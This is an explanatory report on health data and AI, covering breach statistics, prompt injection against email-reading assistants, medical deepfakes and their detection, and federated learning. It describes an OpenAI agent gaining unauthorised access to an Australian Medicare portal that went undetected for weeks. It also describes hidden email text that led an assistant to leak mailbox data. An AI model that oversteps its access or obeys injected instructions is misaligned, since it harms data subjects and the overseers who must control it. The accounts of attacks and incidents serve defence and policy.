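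CNIL says that the likelihood of extraction must be "insignificant" but gives no number. Ronaghi's model would almost certainly fail this European test, since other people can reasonably get hold of an appointment reminder. The small coded model of Stibbe and colleagues is a harder case because it retained a trace of its patients, but the attacks recovered nothing useful about any of them.

A developer whose model is not anonymous may still be able to offer it inside a system that filters its output and prevents people from copying the model. CNIL accepts that using such a system can fall outside the GDPR, but only if the developer tests the whole system against attacks. Restricting access alone does not make a model anonymous.

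The answer also affects developers who trained a model unlawfully. Slides from the EDPB (2025) summarise the position that unlawful training should not affect the model's later operation if the model is anonymous. Patients whose records a company had used without a legal ground might then be able to complain about the training but not to stop the product.

The EU court's later ruling in *EDPS v SRB* could complicate this. If its reasoning about pseudonymised data applies to models, a model that reproduces coded histories could be personal data for the hospital that holds the list of names, but not for a clinic abroad that buys the model. In the European Health Data Space, a model that fails the EDPB's tests would presumably have to stay inside the secure computing environment.

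## Does AI make breaches of health data more likely or more damaging?

AI creates new ways for health records to leak, and it can increase the number of records that a single failure exposes. However, a thief who breaks into a hospital's records doesn't need to query a model or match scans, and the largest recent breach of health data has no known connection with AI.

### What went wrong in 2024

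American health care providers, insurers and their vendors must report breaches of unencrypted patient data. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* counts 663 breaches in 2024 that each affected at least 500 people. Together they affected about 242.9 million people, although someone whose data was in two breaches counts twice.

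| Cause | Large breaches | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking or another IT incident | 534 | 241,582,022 |
| Unauthorised access or disclosure | 108 | 1,256,501 |
| Theft of devices or paper | 16 | 54,500 |
| Improper disposal | 3 | 9,809 |
| Loss | 2 | 5,224 |

The figures can't show how many breaches involved AI, because the reporting form allows one cause per breach and AI is not among the choices. If a worker uploads a patient list to a chatbot, the hospital will probably report an unauthorised disclosure. If a criminal steals a password using a convincing email written by AI, the hospital will report hacking.

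Many breaches did not involve AI. The largest loss was a misplaced USB drive with data on 4,265 people, and the largest theft was of a health care provider's phone. In most of the disposal cases, staff threw paper records into ordinary bins. Another 74,299 smaller breaches affected 340,618 people. Many happened because someone sent a letter or test result to the wrong patient, or because employees looked up the records of colleagues and relatives.

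There were 656 large breaches in 2020 and about as many in 2024, though the number reached 732 in 2023. Chatbots became an everyday tool in those years, so any increase AI caused in large breaches was too small to see by 2024. These figures are weak evidence about 2026, because AI agents have become far more capable since 2024.

Investigators found many older weaknesses. Organisations often added multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) only after a breach. Some never checked their records of who had used their systems.

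### Change Healthcare

On 21 February 2024 a criminal group known as ALPHV or BlackCat attacked Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American insurance claims. The group used ransomware, which encrypts files so that their owner can't open them. Change disconnected its systems to limit the damage, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* page of its owner, UnitedHealth Group. In May 2024 UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the attackers had used a stolen login on a remote-access portal without multi-factor authentication, and he described no use of AI.

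Change took almost a year and a half to settle on the number of people affected. Its first report of the breach to HHS, on 19 July 2024, gave the number as 500, the minimum for a listing on the department's public breach portal, while Change was still counting, according to HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*. Press reports later gave 100 million and then 190 million, according to the American Hospital Association's news item *Reports*. HHS's annual report puts the figure at about 192 million. Its portal has shown 192.7 million since August 2025, according to HIPAA Journal.

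This attack accounts for 79% of the people affected by large breaches in 2024, according to Paubox's *OCR reports 242 million records exposed in 2024*. Without it, the year's total would have been about 51 million, less than half of the 113 million in 2023. Totals like these depend mostly on whether criminals got into one very large company, so they are a poor guide to how well hospitals in general protect their data.

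### More vendors and larger collections

Most of the people affected by the Change Healthcare breach had probably never dealt with the company, which received their claims from doctors and insurers. A vendor that scores X-rays or drafts notes for hundreds of clinics similarly receives data through those clinics about patients who have probably never dealt with it.

Business associates filed only 16% of the large-breach reports in 2024, but those reports covered 85% of the people affected. Even excluding the Change attack, a breach at a business associate affected about 140,000 people on average, compared with 68,000 for a breach at a health care provider. The Maryland Health Care Commission's *Health Care Data Breaches* (2025) also attributes more than half of the breached records it counts to a few events: a 2015 breach at the insurer Anthem, breaches at third parties in 2023, and the Change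 attack.

These figures cover vendors of every kind, and AI vendors are probably still a small part of them. But each new vendor adds a copy of the data. Suppose each organisation holding Anna's X-ray has a 1% chance of a breach each year. If only her hospital has it, the chance of at least one breach in ten years is about 10%. If a developer, a labelling contractor, a cloud company and a second hospital also hold copies, and their risks are independent, the chance rises to about 40%. Some of those copies will have no name attached, which makes them less useful to a thief.

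One large breach in 2024 involved a company that sells AI. The department's report describes a business associate that accidentally posted the data of 483,126 people on its website, the largest unauthorised disclosure of the year. The report doesn't name the company, but the number matches a breach reported in 2025 by Serviceaide, which sells AI-based IT support. Serviceaide had left a database with information about patients of Catholic Health, a hospital system in western New York, open to the public for several weeks. The AI itself seems to have played no part in the breach, and any software company could have made the same mistake. But to use the product, the hospital system had shared its patients' data with one more company.

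Pooling records for training also makes the worst possible breach larger. If 100 hospitals each held a million records and each had a 1% chance per year of a breach exposing all its records, an average of a million records would leak each year. If the hospitals moved everything into one database with the same 1% risk, the average would still be a million, but a single breach would expose all 100 million. A single database can be safer if its owner spends more on security than any one hospital could. But in practice, hospitals that contribute to a training set keep their original records, so the pool is an additional target.

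### Assistants that can open many records

A clinician may want an AI assistant that can search a patient's whole history, read incoming letters and draft replies. Such an assistant needs access to many records and some way to send information out.

That combination creates a problem ordinary software doesn't have. A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from other text. Someone can therefore hide an instruction in a document, and the assistant may follow it as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

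In 2025 the security company Radware found such a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that could read a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make the agent pass on private data from the mailbox without the user clicking on anything. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw after Radware told the company. The discovery doesn't show that anyone has stolen patients' records this way, but hospitals receive referral letters and messages from outside every day, and an assistant that reads them would face the same kind of risk.

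The damage a misdirected assistant can do depends on its permissions. If it can open only the record of the patient in the room and can't send anything outside the hospital, an attacker has little to gain. Hospitals will be tempted to allow more, because an assistant that can search every record is more useful. ASD (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber agency, advises organisations to set explicit limits on what an agent may do by itself. It also suggests logging the agent's actions, setting up alerts for unusual behaviour and keeping a way to stop it. Logs are of little use if nobody at the hospital reads them, which was one of the failings American investigators found in 2024.

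### Attackers and defenders with AI

Security agencies have become much more alarmed about attackers who use AI. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months (iTnews, *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*). In October an Australian security agency called the threat "unprecedented" and said that criminals and state-backed hackers were using AI to find weaknesses faster and attack on a larger scale (The Straits Times, *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat*, 2026). The agency issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80%. That increase is weak evidence about hospitals because it covers organisations of every kind and partly reflects how hard the agency looks for threats.

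AI could also make a breach more damaging after the records are stolen. A criminal with ten million stolen records used to need weeks to find the ones worth using for blackmail. A language model can read through them and pick out patients with an HIV diagnosis and a well-paid job. The patients with the most to lose from exposure would be hurt most, even if the number of stolen records stayed the same.

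Defenders can also use AI to find security flaws. In October 2026 security researchers used it to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The Australian government took several of its sites offline and urgently repaired them, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The minister for cybersecurity, Tony Burke, wants agencies to use AI to "find vulnerabilities before others do". Software can also check every access to patients' records, which no security team has time to do by hand, and flag suspicious cases such as a clerk opening a neighbour's file.

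Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers depends on how fast defenders can act on what they learn. A government that can take a website down for a day benefits from early warning, but a small hospital with two IT staff may take months to install an update and can't easily switch off its record system while patients are on the wards. Once a flaw is public, attackers can look for hospitals that haven't fixed it. AI also doesn't help a hospital that leaves a remote-access portal protected only by a password.

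### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into a government health website without any hacker directing it. The agent was an internal OpenAI system that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and researchers there had asked it to look into medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Early on 19 June it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

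The agent retrieved non-public files as well as public ones. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal held non-sensitive statistics, such as spending figures, and that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI told the agency that its review had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". On that evidence, the incident breached a health agency's security but not its patients' data.

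OpenAI didn't notice the intrusion at the time. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after looking back through billions of the company's training and evaluation runs. OpenAI didn't tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. It emailed a mailbox meant for security tips from the public.

Nobody at the agency saw the email until the next afternoon, about 36 hours later. Staff began checking the report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. They also told the national cyber security centre that day (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI's email. Albanese told the public on 24 September, more than three months after the intrusion. The released messages show that officials had worried that OpenAI would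 announce it first.

Both sides were slow, but OpenAI caused much more of the delay. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker that if one of the best-resourced AI laboratories can't see what its own agent is doing in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either. A hospital that gives an agent access to patients' records would need to find out what it was doing within minutes.

In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It classed two of them as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. These cases came to light because OpenAI searched its own records and published what it found, and a company that didn't search would have nothing to report. Since 16 September OpenAI has had a voluntary process for such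 disclosures, which it describes in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

### Australia's response

Prime Minister Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and ordered a rapid review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* asked officials to examine what AI companies should have to report, how agencies share information and whether existing offences and penalties are adequate. Albanese also sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of a parliamentary committee and described new internal controls, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

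On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It kept the report secret, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. He called the direct effects of the incident minor but said a similar one elsewhere might be more serious. The government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that don't quickly report cyber incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. The recommendations also include a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their AI models from causing harm.

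None of this binds AI companies yet. The third recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), although according to that article's headline, Australia will require it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the proposals set no reporting rule or start date. Legislation should follow in 2027. When journalists asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly.

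### How soon patients find out

Breach notification laws give patients a chance to protect themselves, for example by watching for fraud or preparing for a diagnosis to become known. HIPAA sets long deadlines, and its requirements depend partly on how many people are affected. The GDPR and the version the UK kept after leaving the EU give organisations much less time but let them first assess whether the risk requires notification.

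| | HIPAA | GDPR, in the EU and the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the regulator | Within 60 days of discovery for 500 people or more; for fewer, within 60 days of the end of the year | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| Telling patients | Within 60 days of discovery | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
| Telling the media | If the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state | No general duty |
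| A vendor's duty | Tell the hospital within 60 days | Tell the hospital without undue delay |

HIPAA gives organisations at most 60 days to give notice of a breach, and they must not delay unreasonably within that time. If a vendor takes 60 days to tell a hospital and the hospital takes another 60 to write to its patients, the patients may hear four months after the vendor found out. After the Change attack, HHS said the hospitals' 60 days would not begin until Change or its owner had given them the information they needed. HIPAA entitles patients to a notice even if the breach affects only one person, but the number affected determines how soon the hospital must tell the regulator, whether the breach appears on the public portal and whether the hospital must tell the media.

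HIPAA also has a risk test, which presumes that any improper access is a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data was compromised. The organisation must consider what the data contained, who received it, whether anyone viewed it and what has since reduced the risk.

After a data breach, a UK hospital must weigh the likelihood and severity of harm. If it loses an encrypted laptop and has a backup, it may not have to report the loss to anyone. If it emails an HIV clinic's patient list to a stranger, it should tell both the regulator and the patients. UK Biobank's volunteers heard about the listings of their data six days after the regulator did. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 96 and requiring reports to the regulator only for high-risk breaches. That would spare regulators many trivial reports,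 but they would also see fewer of the small incidents that can give early warning of a faulty product.

American breach notification rules have a gap for AI training data. If someone steals a training set that meets HIPAA's standard for de-identification, HIPAA doesn't require the developer to tell anyone, even though the thief may be able to match some of the scans to people. In Europe, the theft of pseudonymised records would usually count as a breach for the hospital that holds the list of names, and the hospital could warn its patients. An American hospital that had kept such a list could choose to do the same. Health apps outside HIPAA fall under a separate Federal Trade Commission rule.

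The Medicare case fits none of these laws well. If the agent had taken patients' records, the 29 days between OpenAI's internal note and its email would have been within HIPAA's limit and far beyond the GDPR's. But these laws require notification from the organisation that held the data and its vendors, and OpenAI was neither. It was in the position of the intruder, and people learned of the intrusion only because of OpenAI's own logs. If Australia makes AI companies report such incidents, it will have to decide when the deadline starts. A deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened the eight weeks in which OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done.

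## What harm can fake scans and fake images of patients do?

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or voice that passes as genuine. In medicine, the term covers invented X-rays, real scans with a tumour added and false videos of patients. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, separate manipulated scans from impersonation because the first requires checking whether the evidence is authentic and the second requires checking whether the person is who they seem to be. It also matters whether the fake shows a real patient.

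| Fake | What the maker needs | Whom it harms | Main wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scan of nobody | A written description | Insurers, courts and researchers who rely on it | Fraud, if someone presents it as evidence |
| A real patient's scan with disease added or removed | The scan and, to mislead her doctor, access to the hospital's systems | The patient, or her insurer if she altered it herself | A falsehood about her health, and a breach of privacy if someone took the scan |
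| A photograph, video or voice of an identifiable patient | A few pictures or a short recording, often from social media | The patient and anyone the fake deceives | A falsehood about her, and often sexual abuse or fraud |

A fake scan of a nonexistent patient doesn't breach anyone's privacy unless the generator copied a scan from its training data, but it can harm a real patient if someone puts her name on it. For example, a criminal who has stolen Anna's insurance number could use a fake X-ray of a broken hip to bill for treatment. Her claims history would then show an injury she never had, and a later doctor or insurer may believe she had it. The National Health Care Anti-Fraud Association warns that criminals can use AI to falsify medical records and create synthetic patient identities, according to Insurance Business' *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to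 detect*.

### Can radiologists spot an invented X-ray?

In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (Radiology, March 2026), Tordjman and colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries. They mixed 77 real X-rays of various parts of the body with 77 that ChatGPT had made using GPT-4o. The radiologists first rated the quality of each image and gave a diagnosis without knowing the study's purpose. Seven of them (41%) noticed without prompting that some of the images were AI-generated.

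The researchers then told the participants that some images were fake and asked them to sort the real from the fake. The participants were right 75% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On a separate set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by RoentGen, a generator designed to produce such images, the participants were right 70% of the time.

Individual scores on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher. Years of experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better than others. Tordjman said in the release that the fakes "often look too perfect", with very smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and clean fractures that may cross only one side of the bone.

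Four AI models sorted the ChatGPT images too. GPT-4o got 85% right and GPT-5 got 83%, while Llama 4 Maverick got 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 56%. GPT-4o had made the fakes, which may have helped the two OpenAI models. No model found every fake in either set.

Tordjman's team ran these tests between April and August 2025, and image generators have improved since. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two newer generators, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. They had each generator make two X-rays for each of 320 real radiology reports, one from the written findings alone and the other by using those findings to add the disease to a normal X-ray of a different patient of the same sex and similar age.

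Four radiologists who knew they were looking for fakes identified 56.1% of the X-rays made from text alone but only 34.0% of those built on a real X-ray. They identified 30.2% of the fakes that gpt-image-2 built on a real X-ray. A generator that starts from a real X-ray does not have to create the ribs, the heart and the grain of the image, where many fakes contain errors. Fakes showing collapsed lungs were the easiest to spot, perhaps because generators often draw the thin line at the lung's edge poorly.

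The radiologists also called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake. Fakes made up 80% of the images in the experiment, but they would be a much smaller share of what an insurer receives. If 100 of every 100,000 X-rays were fakes built on real scans, equally accurate radiologists would flag 34 of them along with about 7,600 genuine ones, so more than 99% of the people under suspicion would have sent genuine X-rays.

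The experiment may have made detection harder than in a hospital, because the radiologists saw cropped, converted pictures instead of the original files. The researchers also didn't check whether the fakes showed the disease correctly. A specialist examining a claim might still spot a fake that looks like a real chest scan but shows an implausible pneumonia.

### The patient inside the fake

Fakes built on real scans make a simple kind of fraud possible. Wang and colleagues point out that a person could turn their own normal chest X-ray into evidence of illness for an insurance claim or a disability certificate. The fake would show the same ribs and heart as the claimant's older X-rays, so a specialist who compared them might not detect the fraud.

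A patient may still be recognisable in a fake X-ray made from their real one. *RoentMod* describes a research tool that adds a chosen disease to an existing X-ray, and its developers tested whether the result preserved the person's identity. An attacker with chest-matching software like that of Packhäuser and colleagues might link an altered copy to Anna and conclude that she has a disease that the generator added. A hospital that publishes edited scans should treat them as patients' data, even if every finding in them is false.

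Researchers have good reasons to edit scans. RoentMod's developers made 800 altered X-rays from 100 normal ones to check whether diagnostic AI relies on shortcuts. Khosravi and colleagues describe another project that removed the chest tubes from pictures of collapsed lungs. Doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It will then miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

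### Tampering with a scan inside a hospital

In *CT-GAN*, the best-known demonstration of tampering, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that adds lung cancer to a CT scan or removes it. They used the older, two-network kind of image generator and trained it only on data from a public collection of 888 lung scans. They trained one generator on tissue around real lung nodules and another on tissue from scans without significant nodules. Training each one took 26 hours on a single graphics card.

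To add a tumour, the software cuts a small cube out of the scan and blanks its centre. The generator fills the gap with new tissue that fits its surroundings. The software then adds noise like the scanner's and pastes the cube back. The whole process is automatic, so malware could run it between the scan and the radiologist's reading.

Three radiologists first read 80 scans without knowing about the tampering. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of their readings of healthy patients with an added tumour, and considered a third of the added tumours serious enough for immediate surgery or a biopsy. They judged 94% of patients whose tumours had been removed by the software to be healthy, according to the paper's summary, but the results for each radiologist add up to 81 of 90 readings, or 90%. They made one mistake in 60 readings of the untouched scans.

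After the researchers explained the attack, the radiologists read 20 more scans. Added tumours still misled them 60% of the time, and removed tumours misled them 87% of the time. These figures are rough because the second round included only five scans of each kind. The generator clearly made the fakes more convincing. When the team instead pasted pictures of real tumours into ten scans, one of the radiologists recognised all ten as fake, but also called three genuine tumours fake.

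The team also showed that it could reach the scans. With a hospital's permission, it secretly connected a small device to a CT scanner's network, then intercepted and altered scans. The hospital did not encrypt the traffic between its machines. Its software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the team that its customers left encryption off because "it is not common practice".

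An attacker who can alter scans could frighten a political candidate out of an election or sabotage a drug trial. Mirsky and colleagues also describe a form of blackmail in which criminals alter a few scans and demand money to reveal which ones. This blackmail could do more damage than the altered scans themselves, because doctors would have to doubt every scan in the archive.

There seems to be no publicly documented case of anyone tampering with a patient's scan in this way. *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* said in 2023 that no such attack had happened. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, published in August 2026, describes a hypothetical case in which a radiologist finds a nodule in one of 47 fake images that intruders planted in a hospital's archive. Baydili and colleagues, writing in October, found very little evidence connecting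 medical deepfakes to harm in the clinic.

This is only partly reassuring, because a tumour that someone erased would look like one the radiologist missed, and few hospitals would look for another explanation. But criminals have little reason to alter scans when they already make money from ransomware and stolen records, and most people who want to hurt a particular patient have easier ways than breaking into a scanner's network.

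### Photographs, videos and voices

Clinics hold intimate photographs of their patients. Dermatologists photograph rashes anywhere on the body, and plastic surgeons photograph patients undressed before and after an operation. A clear picture of someone's face is enough to make a sexual deepfake, but a stolen clinical photograph would make the abuse worse because it shows the patient's real body and proves that she had the treatment. A blackmailer could mix real and fake pictures, and the patient could not deny the fakes without discussing the real ones.

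A cosmetic surgery clinic could also use AI to improve a patient's appearance in the "after" picture of an advertisement. This would mislead future customers about what the surgeon can do and misrepresent the patient, who agreed to let people see her real result.

Documented cases of sexual deepfakes made from patients' clinical photographs are hard to find. The best-documented case involving patients concerns their voices. In June 2025 American prosecutors charged five people over a $703 million scheme against Medicare (CMS, 2025). The defendants allegedly obtained patients' Medicare numbers and health information through theft and deceptive marketing, then used AI to make recordings of those patients appearing to agree to receive certain products. They allegedly sold the recordings and the stolen data to laboratories and medical equipment companies, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).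 The announcement of charges doesn't show how closely the recordings resembled the patients' real voices.

*Criminals scamming billions from Medicare using fake AI voices, hacking data* (2026), a New York Post investigation republished by ChinaTechNews, cites federal authorities as saying that a group based in the Philippines trained AI to sound like older Americans when insurers called about suspicious claims. The group may not have needed to copy patients' real voices, because an insurer that has never heard a patient speak can check only whether the voice sounds plausible. Such a scheme violates a patient's privacy when someone steals her insurance number, and then misrepresents her when an AI voice gives consent in her name.

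A cloned voice could also help someone get a patient's records. A former husband who knows Anna's date of birth and has an old voicemail from her could imitate her voice in a call to her clinic. Public reports more often describe scammers using AI voices to pose as health workers and persuade older people to give away their own information, as the same investigation found. A clinic can protect patients from impostors by calling back on the number in the record or releasing files only through the patient portal.

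Doctors are also frequent targets, because their faces help sell products. Peng and Li (2026) of the Chinese news agency Xinhua report in *科学与健康丨多方共治 向医疗领域AI造假“亮红牌”* that fraudsters copied the face and voice of Yu Kang, a nutrition specialist at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, to make fake weight-loss videos. Patients who believe such a video may lose money or delay treatment, even though it does not expose their data.

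### Signatures, watermarks and detectors

The most dependable defence against tampering is for the scanner to sign each image. The scanner computes a short code that changes if any pixel changes, and signs it with a secret key. Viewing software uses the corresponding public key to check that the code still matches the image. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already supports signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any hospital archive use them. RSNA's release recommends adding a signature automatically when a technologist takes the image.

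A digital signature proves only that an image hasn't changed since the scanner signed it. It doesn't help if an intruder controls the scanner's computer, if the viewing software never checks the signature, or if an insurer accepts a screenshot. Most old scans have no signature, so for years to come a missing one won't look suspicious.

Signing can also conflict with de-identification. If the signature covers the whole file, deleting Anna's name invalidates it, and the hospital has to sign the new copy. Provenance records, which list where an image came from and who has changed it, have the same problem. Wang and colleagues recommend these records, along with logs of every transfer. But a full record would show a researcher which hospital made the scan and on what day, and HIPAA's Safe Harbor method requires the hospital to remove exact dates. The hospital could keep the full record and give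 the researcher only confirmation that the scan is genuine.

A scanner could add a watermark, a hidden pattern that breaks when someone alters the image and shows where the change is. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical device that did this, perhaps because the pattern adds noise that could interfere with a diagnosis. A company that runs an image generator can also watermark every image the generator produces. This would catch careless fraudsters, but anyone who runs an open-source generator on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

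Detection software looks for traces that image generators leave. *Enhancing tumor deepfake detection in MRI scans using adversarial feature fusion ensembles* presents a program that could flag suspicious scans before a radiologist opens them, but the study covers only altered tumours in brain MRI. The spread of scores among the AI models in the Radiology study suggests that a detector may do badly on fakes from a generator it was not trained on. Highmark, an American health insurer, is adding a tool that checks medical images pixel by pixel for anomalies, according to TribLive.

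Insurers can also use less technical checks. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), advice from the law firm Debevoise on claims of all kinds, suggests asking for original files and warns against checks so strict that they delay or wrongly deny honest claims. For a medical claim, the simplest check is to get the scan directly from the hospital with the patient's permission. The insurer should request only that scan, so that fraud prevention doesn't become another reason to collect whole records.

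In a hospital, a second scan on a different machine would expose most tampering before a patient has surgery. Comparing a fake with a real image also helps. When Wang's team showed the radiologists each fake they had missed next to the real X-ray with the same findings, the radiologists picked out the fake about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What the laws on sexual deepfakes cover

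In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers real images and AI-made ones that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. Someone who publishes such an image of an adult can go to prison for up to two years, or up to three if the image shows a child. Since May 2026, social media sites and similar platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

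The act therefore protects a patient if a thief posts nude photographs of her, altered or not, from her surgeon's files. It exempts disclosures made in good faith for medical education, diagnosis or treatment, so a surgeon can still show a colleague a picture of a wound. The act punishes publication and threats, but it doesn't punish someone who makes an image and keeps it private.

The European Commission announced in December 2026 that a European Union ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes, had taken effect on 2 December. The ban, introduced by an amendment to the AI Act, also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It should make such apps harder to find in Europe, but it can't remove software that people have already downloaded.

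Neither law would help Anna if someone added a tumour to her X-ray, or made a video of her, clothed, praising a fake cure. She would have to rely on laws against fraud, hacking or defamation. HIPAA binds her clinic but not a stranger who invents a diagnosis for her. Under the GDPR, a false statement about an identifiable person's health can be personal data, so she could ask an organisation that holds it to correct or erase it. China has put more of the duty on publishers, who must label AI-generated health information, according to Peng and Li.

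### A synthetic face as a disguise

The same technology can also protect patients. Medical teachers need pictures and videos of real illness, but a black bar over the eyes doesn't hide a patient's identity well, and it covers part of what students need to see. Software can instead replace the patient's face with an invented one. In a video of a patient with a drooping mouth, it would track how the eyes, lips and cheeks move in each frame and reproduce that movement on the invented face.

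Full-face photographs are on HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers, so replacing a patient's face with a convincing fake removes one of them. Students could still see the mouth droop when the patient tries to smile, which blurring would hide. A patient with a rare condition might then agree to appear in a lecture they would otherwise refuse.

Software that disguises a patient's face in a video works best when the illness doesn't affect the shape of the face. Some genetic conditions give patients distinctive eyes or jaws. If the software keeps those features, the patient's relatives may still recognise her, but if it changes them, students learn the wrong signs. A tattoo, a voice or an unusual way of walking can also identify someone whose face is disguised. Before using such a tool, a medical school could test whether the patient's colleagues recognise her in the altered video, and whether doctors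 reach the same diagnosis from it as from the original.

The school would also need to label the video as altered. Wang and colleagues warn that unlabelled synthetic images in teaching files can introduce unrealistic patterns of disease. The clinic must still protect the original recording.

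## Can hospitals train AI together without pooling their records?

Hospitals can train a shared model while each one keeps its own records. The usual method is federated learning, in which they exchange the model's parameters instead of patients' data. These models are often nearly as accurate as ones trained on pooled records. But the parameters a hospital sends can reveal information about its patients, so the hospital may need to protect the parameters too.

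### One round of training

A central server sends the same starting model to every hospital. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and returns either the new parameters or just the changes to them, which researchers call an update. The server averages the results, giving more weight to hospitals with more data, and sends out the new model for the next round.

Suppose Anna's hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, a second hospital has 3,000 and a third has 6,000. The model has millions of parameters, but we can follow one that starts at 0.50. After local training it is 0.90 at Anna's hospital, 0.70 at the second and 0.60 at the third. The server calculates:

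(1,000 × 0.90 + 3,000 × 0.70 + 6,000 × 0.60) / 10,000 = 0.66

All three hospitals start the next round with 0.66. A plain average would be 0.73, but it would give each X-ray at Anna's hospital six times as much weight as one at the third hospital. The server does the same calculation for every parameter, and the rounds continue until the model stops improving.

In the Cancer AI Alliance, a group of four American cancer centres, each centre trains the model on about 70% of its de-identified records and tests it on the rest, according to Fred Hutch (2026), one of the members. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer AI Alliance debuts cancer research platform* reports that the alliance's first eight projects use data from more than a million patients. One project aims to predict which patients need early radiation after cancer has spread to their bones. Its leader, Clemens Grassberger, compares federated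 learning to the way doctors have always published their results without their patients' records. The comparison is too generous to federated learning, because a model update can contain millions of numbers, while a journal article contains perhaps a few hundred.

### Accuracy compared with pooled training

Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the limits of localization*, predicted kidney injury after heart surgery. They used a simple, one-round form of federated learning in which each hospital trained its own model and a second model learned how to combine their predictions. Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning*, predicted whether intensive-care patients could manage with less help from a ventilator. *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center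 survey data* used answers from an international health survey. The table gives the AUC for each kind of training.

| Study | Training data | One site alone | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 43,926 operations, 23 US hospitals | 0.770 | 0.826 | 0.856 |
| Sheikhalishahi and colleagues | 24,521 patients, 5 databases | 0.68 to 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* | 46,570 people, 27 countries | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

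The ventilator study's figures aren't directly comparable, because the pooled score covers all test patients together, while the federated score is an average across the five databases. In the survey study, the federated model had the higher AUC but a slightly lower accuracy (0.84 against 0.85), so neither was clearly better.

*Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* covers 22,234 people with HIV at six sites in five countries. Federated training came close to pooled training on all four prediction tasks, but some sites gained much more than others. Results were worse in *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis*, a study of pancreatic cancer. On test patients from Berlin, its federated method had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.42, below the 0.50 expected from guessing.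 Pooled training reached 0.55, so neither model would have been much use there.

Researchers can report a pooled result only if all the data is already in one place, so many of these comparisons are simulations. Sheikhalishahi's team, for example, ran all five "sites" on one computer. Real federations face practical problems that a simulation leaves out, and researchers running them often can't tell how well pooled training would have done.

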